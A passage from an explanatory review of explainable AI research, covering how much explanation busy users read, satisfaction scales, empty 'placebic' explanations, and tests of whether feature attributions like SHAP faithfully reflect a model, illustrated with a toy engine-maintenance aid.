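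An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could work for the planner. Suppose 10% of the aid's recommendations are wrong, and she would catch 40% of the wrong ones by reading the explanations. Each one she catches saves her 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, of rescheduling. On average, reading an explanation is then worth

0.10 × 0.40 × 1,800 = 72 seconds

If it takes 20 seconds to read, she gains 52 seconds on average. Suppose a storm has disrupted the schedule, and each second she spends reading matters as much as five ordinary ones. Reading then takes the equivalent of 100 seconds and is still worth only 72, so she does better to skip it.

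Suppose a shorter explanation takes five seconds to read and lets her catch only 20% of the wrong recommendations. It is worth 36 seconds to her, and reading it during the storm takes the equivalent of 25, so it is worth reading even then. On a normal afternoon, however, she would gain only 31 seconds from it, compared with 52 from the longer one. The short version always gives more value per second, but the longer one is better when she has time, so efficiency as a ratio can't determine the right length without accounting for how busy she is. The calculation leaves out any correct recommendations that the explanations would lead her to reject.

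### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The experiments measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

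The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. This fits the account, because anyone can solve a small maze quickly, while tracing a highlighted route through a large one is much easier than searching for the exit.

The format also mattered. Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The list contained the same steps as the highlighting, but people had to work through it move by move. In medium and large mazes, people who got the list overrelied more than those who saw the highlighting. Overreliance did not differ clearly between the list and no explanation in mazes of any size. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was very small and the experiment was exploratory.

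Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In a final experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants chose between the suggestion alone, with a reward of 100 credits, and the suggestion with an explanation, for a smaller reward. The smaller reward changed after each choice until they valued both options about equally. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

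These results suggest that the effort of checking matters, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. People can see from the highlighted route whether the answer is right, since a route through a wall can't be. In the engine case, the planner learns from "Vibration has risen for twenty flights" what the aid relied on, but she still can't see whether the bearing is worn. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as Shapley values don't necessarily show whether a prediction is correct. They also used ideal explanations in a task where mistakes had no serious consequences.

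### How much of an explanation do people read?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, then saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. They spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8% of cases, although the researchers had assumed they would read the explanations.

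In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation that asked readers to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown the explanation missed it. But the case was the easiest in the set, and everyone had already chosen the AI system's suggested answer, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the second step when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

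That is roughly what the cost-benefit account predicts, and it may be a sensible way to save time. But it can let errors through, because a person and an AI system can make the same mistake. If the planner already suspects the left engine, she probably won't read closely enough to notice that the aid's reasons are poor.

Reading time also depended heavily on format. The explanations showed which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when the facts were highlighted in the student's data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the charts and texts came from a second round of the study that used a different AI system.

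Final choices were right 75.1% of the time when people took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. This doesn't show that reading hurt them, because people may simply have taken longer over harder cases. But the slower formats also led more people to change their answers without clearly helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Among people with no experience of AI who saw text, 76.7% changed a wrong first answer when the system was right, and 73.3% abandoned a correct one when the system was wrong. The time they spent seems to have made them more willing to agree without making them better informed. Spillner and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact, so a planned experiment would have to confirm it.

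Scoring the amount of information in each format might help designers choose one in advance. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) calculated such scores for six ways of supporting decisions about meals for people with diabetes. The AI system's confidence level and a chart of how well the person and the system had done so far each scored 0.60. Asking for the person's own confidence scored 1.20, a text explanation 1.52, a visual explanation 1.75, and questions that prompted the person to reflect 1.97.

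The scores didn't predict accuracy very well. Showing confidence levels significantly improved people's decisions, while the performance chart had the same score but only a borderline effect. The paper is also inconsistent about text explanations. Its abstract lists them among the formats that improved accuracy, but its results section reports a gain for visual explanations and none for text. With 18 people per format, the safest conclusion is that a confidence level is easy to read and can help.

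### Decisions against the clock

Most of these experiments had no time limit, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 35 doctors and other clinicians limited time to work through 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each child, they listened to a report that lasted about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding on treatments, including a blood transfusion and brain surgery.

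In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the child's vital signs and injuries as the report went on and marked what was abnormal. In the remaining cases, the same display added a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments when the report ended. The display showed the information behind the recommendations, though it was not a full explanation. One doctor who saw an early design said it let them "peek under the hood of the model".

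People had 1.8 times the odds of making a correct decision when they were given both the findings and recommendations as when they had no support. The findings alone gave them 1.26 times the odds, which was not a significant improvement. Neither kind of support made people take longer. The benefit didn't depend on a perfect system, since a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

But in 134 of the 408 decisions that had a recommendation, clinicians answered and moved on before seeing it. They gave about half of all first answers before the report had covered the physical examination. In those 134 decisions, they would also have missed any explanation that came with the recommendation, however short it was.

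It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. Only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. Among answers that people settled on while the report was still playing, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with findings alone, even though the displays were identical up to that point. Some of that difference may come from how the answers were sorted, since answers changed later were counted in a different group. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of support, so the experiment can't show that the display worked because of the recommendations.

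The timing is probably the most useful part of the pilot's result. The display built up the relevant findings while clinicians were still forming an opinion, and they could check it at a glance. They said they used it to spot abnormal values and check their logic. Experiments with non-experts also suggest that early support saves time. Mastrianni and colleagues cite one by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they got a recommendation before making their own choice rather than after. But early advice is risky when it is wrong, because people in a hurry can stick to it. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, people moved further away from an AI system's wrong predictions when they had more time.

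### Fitting the length to the workload

If the best length for an explanation depends on how busy someone is, an AI system could in principle measure the person's workload and adjust the length. Some methods already limit how much a person sees. LIME limits the number of inputs in an explanation, and a companion method, SP-LIME, limits the number of example cases. But the designer sets these limits in advance, so they don't change with the person's workload.

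Sanneman and Shah argue that workload should determine how much an explanation contains and how often explanations appear, but they didn't test this principle. Sanneman and colleagues later suggested that a designer choose the highest acceptable workload, find the explanation complexity that produces it, and then pick the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity.

Their data show how this might work. In the grid task, the line that best fitted the results was

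workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

If the highest acceptable workload were 130, a map could have a complexity of about 1.5 bits, a little less than that of a map with three equally large regions. In the colour task, however, the line started at 156, so even a map with no information would exceed the limit. A designer would have to fit a new line for each task and display, and probably for each person, since the correlations between complexity and workload were weak.

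There is user data on the procedure's components, but not on adjusting the map to a person's workload. Participants saw maps of different complexity, and their workload and understanding varied roughly as expected. But the maps didn't change in response to workload, and nobody had a second task to do at the same time. The maze and trauma experiments didn't adapt their displays to workload either, and in Tatasciore's experiment people chose the level of detail themselves.

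Measuring workload in time to act on it is also difficult. People fill in NASA-TLX after the task, when it is too late to shorten the explanation. A secondary task would give the pilot more work when she is busiest. Physiological measures could track workload during the task, but she would have to wear sensors or have a camera watch her eyes, and a racing heart could mean fear instead of a heavy workload. A cruder option is to adjust explanations to the situation without measuring the pilot at all. For example, the aid could give its full reasons during cruise and only a few words below 10,000 feet.

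Shortening can also go too far. Sanneman and Shah cite a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness improved people's accuracy more than brevity did. A limit on length doesn't ensure that the explanation keeps what would change the receiver's decision. If the pilot has time for only one bit, it should tell her whether the engine will last until landing. A message of the same length about which sensor raised the alarm would take as much of her attention but wouldn't help her decide what to do.

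## What makes an explanation satisfactory?

Researchers can't directly observe whether a receiver has understood an explanation, so they often ask how she feels about it instead. But a planner can feel that she understands why the aid picked the left engine even when she has learned nothing about the reason. Some experiments have produced this feeling with explanations that contained almost no information.

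### Goodness and satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the *goodness* of an explanation from the *satisfaction* of the person who receives it. Experts judge goodness by checking the explanation against seven yes-or-no items, such as whether it has enough detail and whether it helps them know how to use the tool. These experts should not be the people who built the system.

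Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users judge it themselves after working with the system, by rating eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Three of the statements are:

- "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [tool]."

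The statements closely resemble the checklist and differ mainly in who judges the explanation and when. An engineer might approve a page about bearing wear that the pilot would rate very poorly if she received it while approaching to land.

Neither list covers whether the explanation matches the system's actual reasons. Hoffman's (2019) slides included fidelity among the criteria for goodness, and *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, XAITK's web page about the checklist, describes good explanations as accurate about what they explain. But the checklist items that sound relevant concern the accuracy and trustworthiness of the tool. A judge who sees only an explanation's text couldn't assess its fidelity anyway. For example, "The engine is nearly due for an overhaul" might pass several of the items, even though the aid never used the overhaul date.

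### How reliable is the satisfaction scale?

Researchers often check a scale's reliability with *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how consistently people answer its items. For k items, it is

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

α is 0 if people's answers to the eight statements are unrelated, and 1 if the answers always rise and fall together by the same amount. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues reported 0.86 for their scale. Later studies found lower but acceptable values. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reported 0.746, and *Explaining AI Without Code*, by Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), reported 0.74 in a study of 20 people.

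A consistent scale may still measure the wrong thing. A planner who generally likes the aid might agree with all eight statements without considering each one, which would also raise alpha. Alpha is calculated from ratings given in a single sitting, so it can't show whether she would give the same ratings next week.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The bad versions were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The good versions scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). The scale's eight statements, each rated up to 5, can't total more than 40, so either the printed average is wrong or the volunteers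 used a longer version. Either way, the evidence is weak, and none of the explanations concerned a particular decision by an AI system.

An earlier draft of the scale had a ninth statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details. Many of the 35 people who reviewed the draft at a DARPA meeting found this statement confusing, and the final version leaves it out. It was the only statement for which agreement meant a worse explanation. The final scale therefore doesn't directly penalize explanations that include too much, which is a problem if the receiver is busy.

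Other scales aren't clearly better. The System Causability Scale, for example, has ten items and covers effectiveness and efficiency as well as satisfaction. Its only validation was a small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024).

### Three routes to trust

Research on trust helps explain how someone can be satisfied without learning anything. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It describes three processes that produce trust: affective, analogical and analytic. The National Academies committee applied these processes to explanations.

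- *Affective* trust comes from emotion. People tend to trust whatever makes them feel good, safe or rewarded. An aid could encourage it with "Don't worry, this aircraft is in safe hands."
- *Analogical* trust comes from resemblance to something familiar. The committee's example is a system that earns a pilot's level of trust by talking like a pilot. "Trend monitoring indicates incipient bearing distress" sounds like an experienced engineer.
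- *Analytic* trust comes from following the reasoning. "Vibration has risen for twenty flights on the left engine but not on the right" gives the planner reasons that she can check against the engine's records.

The planner might be satisfied with any of these messages. The analytic one takes the most effort, and the committee warned that an AI system's reasoning may be beyond a typical user's understanding. The other two work faster and don't require the aid to have good reasons. Lee and See also thought that emotions affect people's analysis more than analysis affects their emotions. If so, a planner who already likes the aid may read even the analytic message less critically.

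Trust and satisfaction are different, although researchers often measure them together. The planner could be satisfied with a clear explanation of why she shouldn't trust the aid on a new type of engine. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified. A higher score on either is therefore not always an improvement.

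### Empty explanations

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. People were less willing to accept an empty reason when the inconvenience was larger.

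*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a simulated nutrition app. It calls explanations without information *placebic*, after the placebo. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch.

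One group of ten participants got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third got explanations of how the app apparently used the mother's details and how certain each recommendation was.

| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
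| Feeling of having understood how it worked (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People felt they understood the algorithm about as well with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The empty explanations may also have changed what people chose, but one of them had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.09 for four people against none.

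Bad explanations can also reduce people's confidence. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer followed the AI system when it gave bogus explanations. A possible reason for the difference is that people can see when an explanation points to the wrong part of a picture, while an explanation like "because it is necessary for the algorithm" gives them nothing to disagree with.

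In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. All three groups practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also got empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another got useful explanations, which for the same case said that the person would live a long time and should file later to get higher monthly payments.

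Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations. People who had practised with useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. They did significantly better than people who had practised with empty explanations (p = 0.0025). Compared with people who had practised without explanations, they earned significantly more bonus money (p = 0.036), but their error in years was not significantly lower (p = 0.073).

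People were about equally satisfied with the system whether its explanations were useful or empty. When Shymanski and colleagues tested this, the two average ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). But people given empty explanations weren't significantly more satisfied with their practice than people given none.

### The illusion of understanding

People also overestimate their understanding of things nobody has explained to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then had them explain how these worked or use what they knew. People consistently lowered their ratings afterwards. The effect is stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. People usually notice when they don't know a country's capital,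 but it is much less clear what a complete understanding of a crossbow would include.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI decisions produce the same illusion. The participants, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, weren't technical experts. They played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Colours showed the Shapley value of each fact about the borrower. Participants were less sure that they understood the model after being tested on it.

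Rozenblit and Keil say that one cause of the illusion is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how it works. Shapley values could easily encourage this. In the toy aid's case, the values were 0.4 for vibration and 0.2 for temperature, on top of a healthy engine's score of 0.1. A planner who saw these numbers might expect an engine with high vibration and normal temperature to score 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, just enough for an inspection. The aid would actually give it 0.4 and recommend nothing, because part of vibration's credit came from its combination with temperature. The numbers are correct for the left engine, but she would be wrong to treat them as a rule for other engines.

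She would discover this if someone asked her to predict the aid's advice for a few engines she hadn't seen, and she would probably then rate her own understanding more realistically. Researchers who want to use such ratings could therefore give a short test first, though the test results would be more informative than the ratings.

### Do ratings predict performance?

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations help people form a good mental model of the system, which helps them trust it appropriately and perform well. They recommended measuring each step separately.

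Buçinca and colleagues challenged it in 2020. As Shymanski and colleagues summarise their argument, neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models predict well how explanations work in human-AI teams, so researchers should measure the team's performance. A good mental model isn't enough because a planner could predict every recommendation the aid makes and still follow the wrong ones. Knowing what the aid will recommend doesn't tell her whether the engine has a fault.

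Ratings were a more mixed guide to performance in the Social Security experiment. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the cases tended to make smaller errors in the test (r = −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect relationship), as did people who felt that the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39). Satisfaction with the system, which included how much people enjoyed it, was almost unrelated to their errors (r = −0.07). If a designer can use only a questionnaire, it is probably better to ask about specific kinds of help than about enjoyment.

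Even the ratings that correlated with performance may not have predicted it, because people filled in the questionnaire after the test, when they had already seen their errors and bonuses. Someone who had just done well had good reason to say that the practice had helped. Ratings collected before the test might have correlated less strongly with the results.

Designers also need ratings to identify the better of two explanations, but these ratings failed to do so. People rated the useful explanations somewhat more helpful than the empty ones, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.091), even with 63 people in each group. The two groups' test scores differed clearly.

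Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a new explanation with an empty one, and not only with no explanation. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether people benefited from the content or just liked getting an explanation. Even with this comparison, ratings alone may not be enough.

### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can present the same reasons as a friendly paragraph or as an engineer's report, and it can write just as fluently when it has no reasons to give. The planner therefore can't reliably judge from an explanation's style whether there is any analysis behind it. Writing that sounded expert used to require some knowledge of the subject, either from the writer or from the programmer whose software produced the text.

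Sarkar (2024) argued that the text language models produce to "explain" their own output isn't really an explanation, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Believing that it does could cause significant harm. Sarkar still thought such text could be useful for prompting people to think critically about an answer.

More recent work suggests that readability may discourage critical thinking. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), citing a 2025 paper by Suh and colleagues, notes that explanations from language models are more readable but can reinforce overreliance. The student dropout experiments, in which AI novices who read text often adopted wrong suggestions, partly fit this.

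Those experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency, because the texts and charts may also have differed in content. A direct test would give one group the reasons in a fluent paragraph, a second group the same reasons in a bare list, and a third group an equally fluent paragraph with no reasons. If people followed wrong advice equally often after either paragraph and less often after the list, fluency would be the likely cause.

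### Why satisfaction still matters

People may not read an explanation they don't want, however accurate it is. Beretta and Rinzivillo argue that designers have paid too little attention to whether people want explanations. They use a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by estimating three kinds of value:

- *Instrumental* value is whether the information will help them act. The planner expects the aid's reasons to help her decide about tomorrow's schedule.
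- *Hedonic* value is how the information will make them feel. She may not want to read that she overlooked the vibration last week.
- *Cognitive* value is whether the information will improve their understanding. A mechanic who is curious about bearings might read the explanation even if someone else makes the decision.

Each value can be positive, negative or zero, which leads people to seek, avoid or ignore the information. Vasconcelos and colleagues had attributed people's decisions to read explanations to effort and expected gain. According to the theory of these values, people may also avoid an explanation that is short, easy and useful because they expect it to be unpleasant.

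People also estimate these values badly. In Beretta and Rinzivillo's examples, someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks assumes they know how it thinks and skips the explanation when it does something unexpected. Another person skips the "limitations" section of a financial plan because it would make them anxious. The opposite mistake is to keep asking why a forecast is bad when nothing can be done about it. These examples are plausible, but the article is a position paper and doesn't report an experiment of its own.

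*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) notes that explanations often feel satisfying, and suggests that one might expect this feeling to motivate people to look for more explanations. The feeling could equally lead people to end an inquiry too early.

Satisfaction therefore matters mainly because people may not read explanations they find unsatisfactory. Poor ratings from planners are a problem for the aid's designers even if tests show that the explanations are accurate. The designers also have to find out what planners learned from the explanations, even when the ratings are high.

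### Fitting an explanation to its receiver without flattering her

Some qualities that make an explanation satisfying also make it more useful. Abarca and colleagues gave ten novices and ten experts in machine learning the same explanations of a model's predictions, including Shapley values. The novices tended to rate them more highly than the experts, who were more critical of their detail and completeness. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082), though unsurprising. Abarca and colleagues concluded that a system should adjust the depth of its explanations to the user's expertise and task.

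Familiar language helps in a similar way. The National Academies committee thought that an explanation would seem more credible if it used the terms and formats of the receiver's own field, and that an intensely mathematical one might seem less credible. For a mechanic, "Vibration is above the limit in the maintenance manual" is more familiar and easier to use than a probability from a neural network. This wording does no harm as long as the aid actually compared the vibration with that limit.

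Fitting the tone to the user's personality is riskier. Lee and See report that people more readily accept software whose apparent personality resembles their own. Dominant people tend to prefer computers that use phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". But "definitely" and "perhaps" also express how certain the advice is. If the aid chose between them to suit each planner's personality, two planners could get the same recommendation from the same readings but form different ideas of how likely a fault is.

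This suggests that designers can fit an explanation's vocabulary, order and amount of detail to the receiver, as long as people who face the same decision end up with the same view of the risk. The explanation becomes flattery when the receiver's wishes change that view.

Suppose the planner hopes to keep the aircraft in service. A flattering explanation could begin with the engine's normal temperature, oil pressure and fuel use, and mention the vibration in the last line. It might be entirely true, and she might well rate it higher than an explanation that began with the vibration. A designer who chose between versions by their ratings would then keep the flattering one. To detect this, the designer could ask planners how likely they think a fault is after reading each version, and compare their answers with the aid's own estimate.

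## What makes an explanation accurate, and how is that tested?

The planner can say whether an explanation convinces her, but she can't tell from reading it whether it describes how the aid made its decision. Testing that means checking the explanation against the aid, usually by changing either the engine's readings or the aid itself and seeing whether the explanation still fits.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

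Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can give the true reason for a bad decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The maintenance aid's explanation that "the engine is nearly due for an overhaul" was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the program's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

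Several obvious ways to test an explanation's accuracy measure something else. For example, asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

Comparing explanations with experts' opinions has a similar problem. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which seven methods of highlighting chest X-rays all did significantly worse than radiologists. This matters to a doctor who uses the highlights to find disease, but it doesn't show that the highlights misrepresent the model. If the model relied on a hospital's watermark in the corner of the image, a faithful method would highlight the watermark, and a radiologist would judge that highlight wrong.

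Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

People don't reliably meet this standard themselves. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments on "choice blindness" in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made.

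### Does the explanation agree with the model?

If an explanation takes the form of a rule or a surrogate model, a tester can run it on the same inputs as the original system and count how often the two agree. Researchers call this rate of agreement *fidelity*. The toy aid recommends an inspection for two of the eight possible combinations of readings, those where vibration and temperature are both high.

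| Rule given as the explanation | Agreement with the aid |
|---|---|
| inspect when vibration and temperature are high | 8 of 8 |
| inspect when vibration is high | 6 of 8 |
| inspect when vibration and hours are high | 6 of 8 |
| never inspect | 6 of 8 |

"Inspect when vibration is high" omits temperature but includes a reading that the aid uses. "Inspect when vibration and hours are high" is false because the aid doesn't use hours, yet it scores just as well. A rule of never inspecting also gets the same score, because most combinations don't call for an inspection.

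Real data can make the false rule look even better. Suppose that in this airline's fleet, engines with many hours always run hot and the others never do. The rule about vibration and hours would then agree with the aid on every engine, so comparing it with past recommendations would never show that it is false. Phillips and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani for the point that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people about the model.

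### Changing the inputs

The tester can expose the false rule by changing one reading at a time. The left engine has high vibration, temperature and hours, and it scores 0.7. With normal hours it still scores 0.7, so hours can't be a reason for the recommendation. With normal vibration the score falls to 0.2, which reverses the recommendation. A normal temperature would also reverse it, so the explanation "vibration is high" is incomplete.

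Researchers have turned this idea into two standard scores. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's output falls when the tester removes the inputs that the explanation cites, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those inputs, so lower is better. If removing a reading means setting it to normal, the scores for the left engine are:

| Inputs cited | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
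|---|---|---|
| vibration | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| vibration and hours | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| vibration and temperature | 0.6 | 0 |
| all three | 0.6 | 0 |

Neither score gets worse when an explanation cites hours. An explanation that cites every input gets the best possible result on both, so a tester also has to limit how many inputs an explanation can cite or check each one separately.

Removing one input at a time can miss an input's importance when another input would produce the same result. Suppose the aid recommended an inspection whenever either vibration or temperature was high. On an engine with both, removing vibration would change nothing because temperature would still trigger the recommendation. The explanation "vibration" would therefore score zero on comprehensiveness, yet it would score perfectly on sufficiency because high vibration alone triggers the recommendation.

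Another measure, *infidelity*, is how badly the numbers in a feature attribution predict changes in the output. The Shapley values of 0.4 for vibration and 0.2 for temperature predict that the output will fall by 0.4 if vibration becomes normal, but it actually falls by 0.5. They correctly predict a fall of 0.6 if both become normal. Values of 0.5 and 0.3 would correctly predict the effect of each single change, but would predict a fall of 0.8 for the joint change. No pair of values predicts all three changes correctly, so which attribution looks more faithful depends on which changes the tester tries. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't distinguish the two attributions, because both attributions rank the inputs in the same order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that these three measures disagree, although researchers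 use all of them to measure the same property.

Some tests also favour certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a test of whether an attribution's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline. Shapley values are designed to do this, so they pass automatically.

Changing inputs can also create cases unlike anything in the model's training data. If the aid's training data included no very hot engines with normal vibration, its score for one may be poor evidence of how it treats real engines. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered those kinds of change. Under this definition, a test that hides words is fair only for a model trained on text with hidden words.

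In a 2019 benchmark called ROAR, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that an explanation marked as important, retrained the model on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy it lost. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining keeps the altered images from being unfamiliar to the model, but it also produces a different model. If the new model does well by using other pixels, the original may still have relied on the ones that were removed.

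### Scrambling the model

A tester can also change the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with *saliency maps*, which colour an image to show which parts mattered to the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. Randomising every layer erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

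When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was scrambled. Maps from a third group of methods, including Integrated Gradients, looked much as before, but their values changed. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been scrambled, although the map's signed values no longer ranked in the same order as the originals.

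In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The labels then had no relation to what the images showed, so the network could only memorise them, which it did with over 95% accuracy. For an image of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, much as it had for a network trained on the correct labels.

The failed maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about any model, and found the two strikingly similar. People who see a bird's outline in a map naturally assume that the network's output depended on the bird.

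Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change along with the model and still be wrong about both versions. Failing it may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When a picture contains only one object, such as a bird, there may be little else for any map to highlight. When the paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation passed.

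### Models with known workings

Those images with several objects also allowed a more direct test. The researchers knew which object a well-trained network had to use, and the map highlighted it. We can check explanations of the toy aid in the same way, because we know it ignores hours. When temperature and hours always rose together, SHAP gave hours an attribution of 0.1, which doesn't describe what the formula uses.

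On harder cases the results are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for features inside a model that processes text. It used 100 pairs of inputs that were nearly identical except for a known edit, which either removed or inserted something. The test measured how well the attributions distinguished the edited features from randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.52 for removals and 0.79 for insertions. The edits moved the measured output in the expected direction only 77% of the time for removals and 70% for insertions, so they were an imperfect standard for judging the attributions.

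This is probably the best kind of test for finding methods that don't work. Passing it is weaker evidence that a method works, because researchers can only plant an answer in a model or an input they control, and the aid an airline buys may work in ways nobody thought to plant.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues showed that explanations of the same model often conflict. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP frequently contradicted each other on four real-world datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that practitioners couldn't reliably resolve the conflicts.

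Some of this disagreement is harmless. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method fills in missing inputs and how it treats effects that inputs have only in combination. In the toy case, LIME gave vibration 0.46, the Shapley value was 0.4, and changing vibration alone moved the score by 0.5. Each number is a correct answer to a slightly different question. The disagreement does harm when the planner gets a number without being told which question it answers, or when a designer tries several methods and shows her the most reassuring result. *GRANITE* looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree, so that the choice of method matters less.

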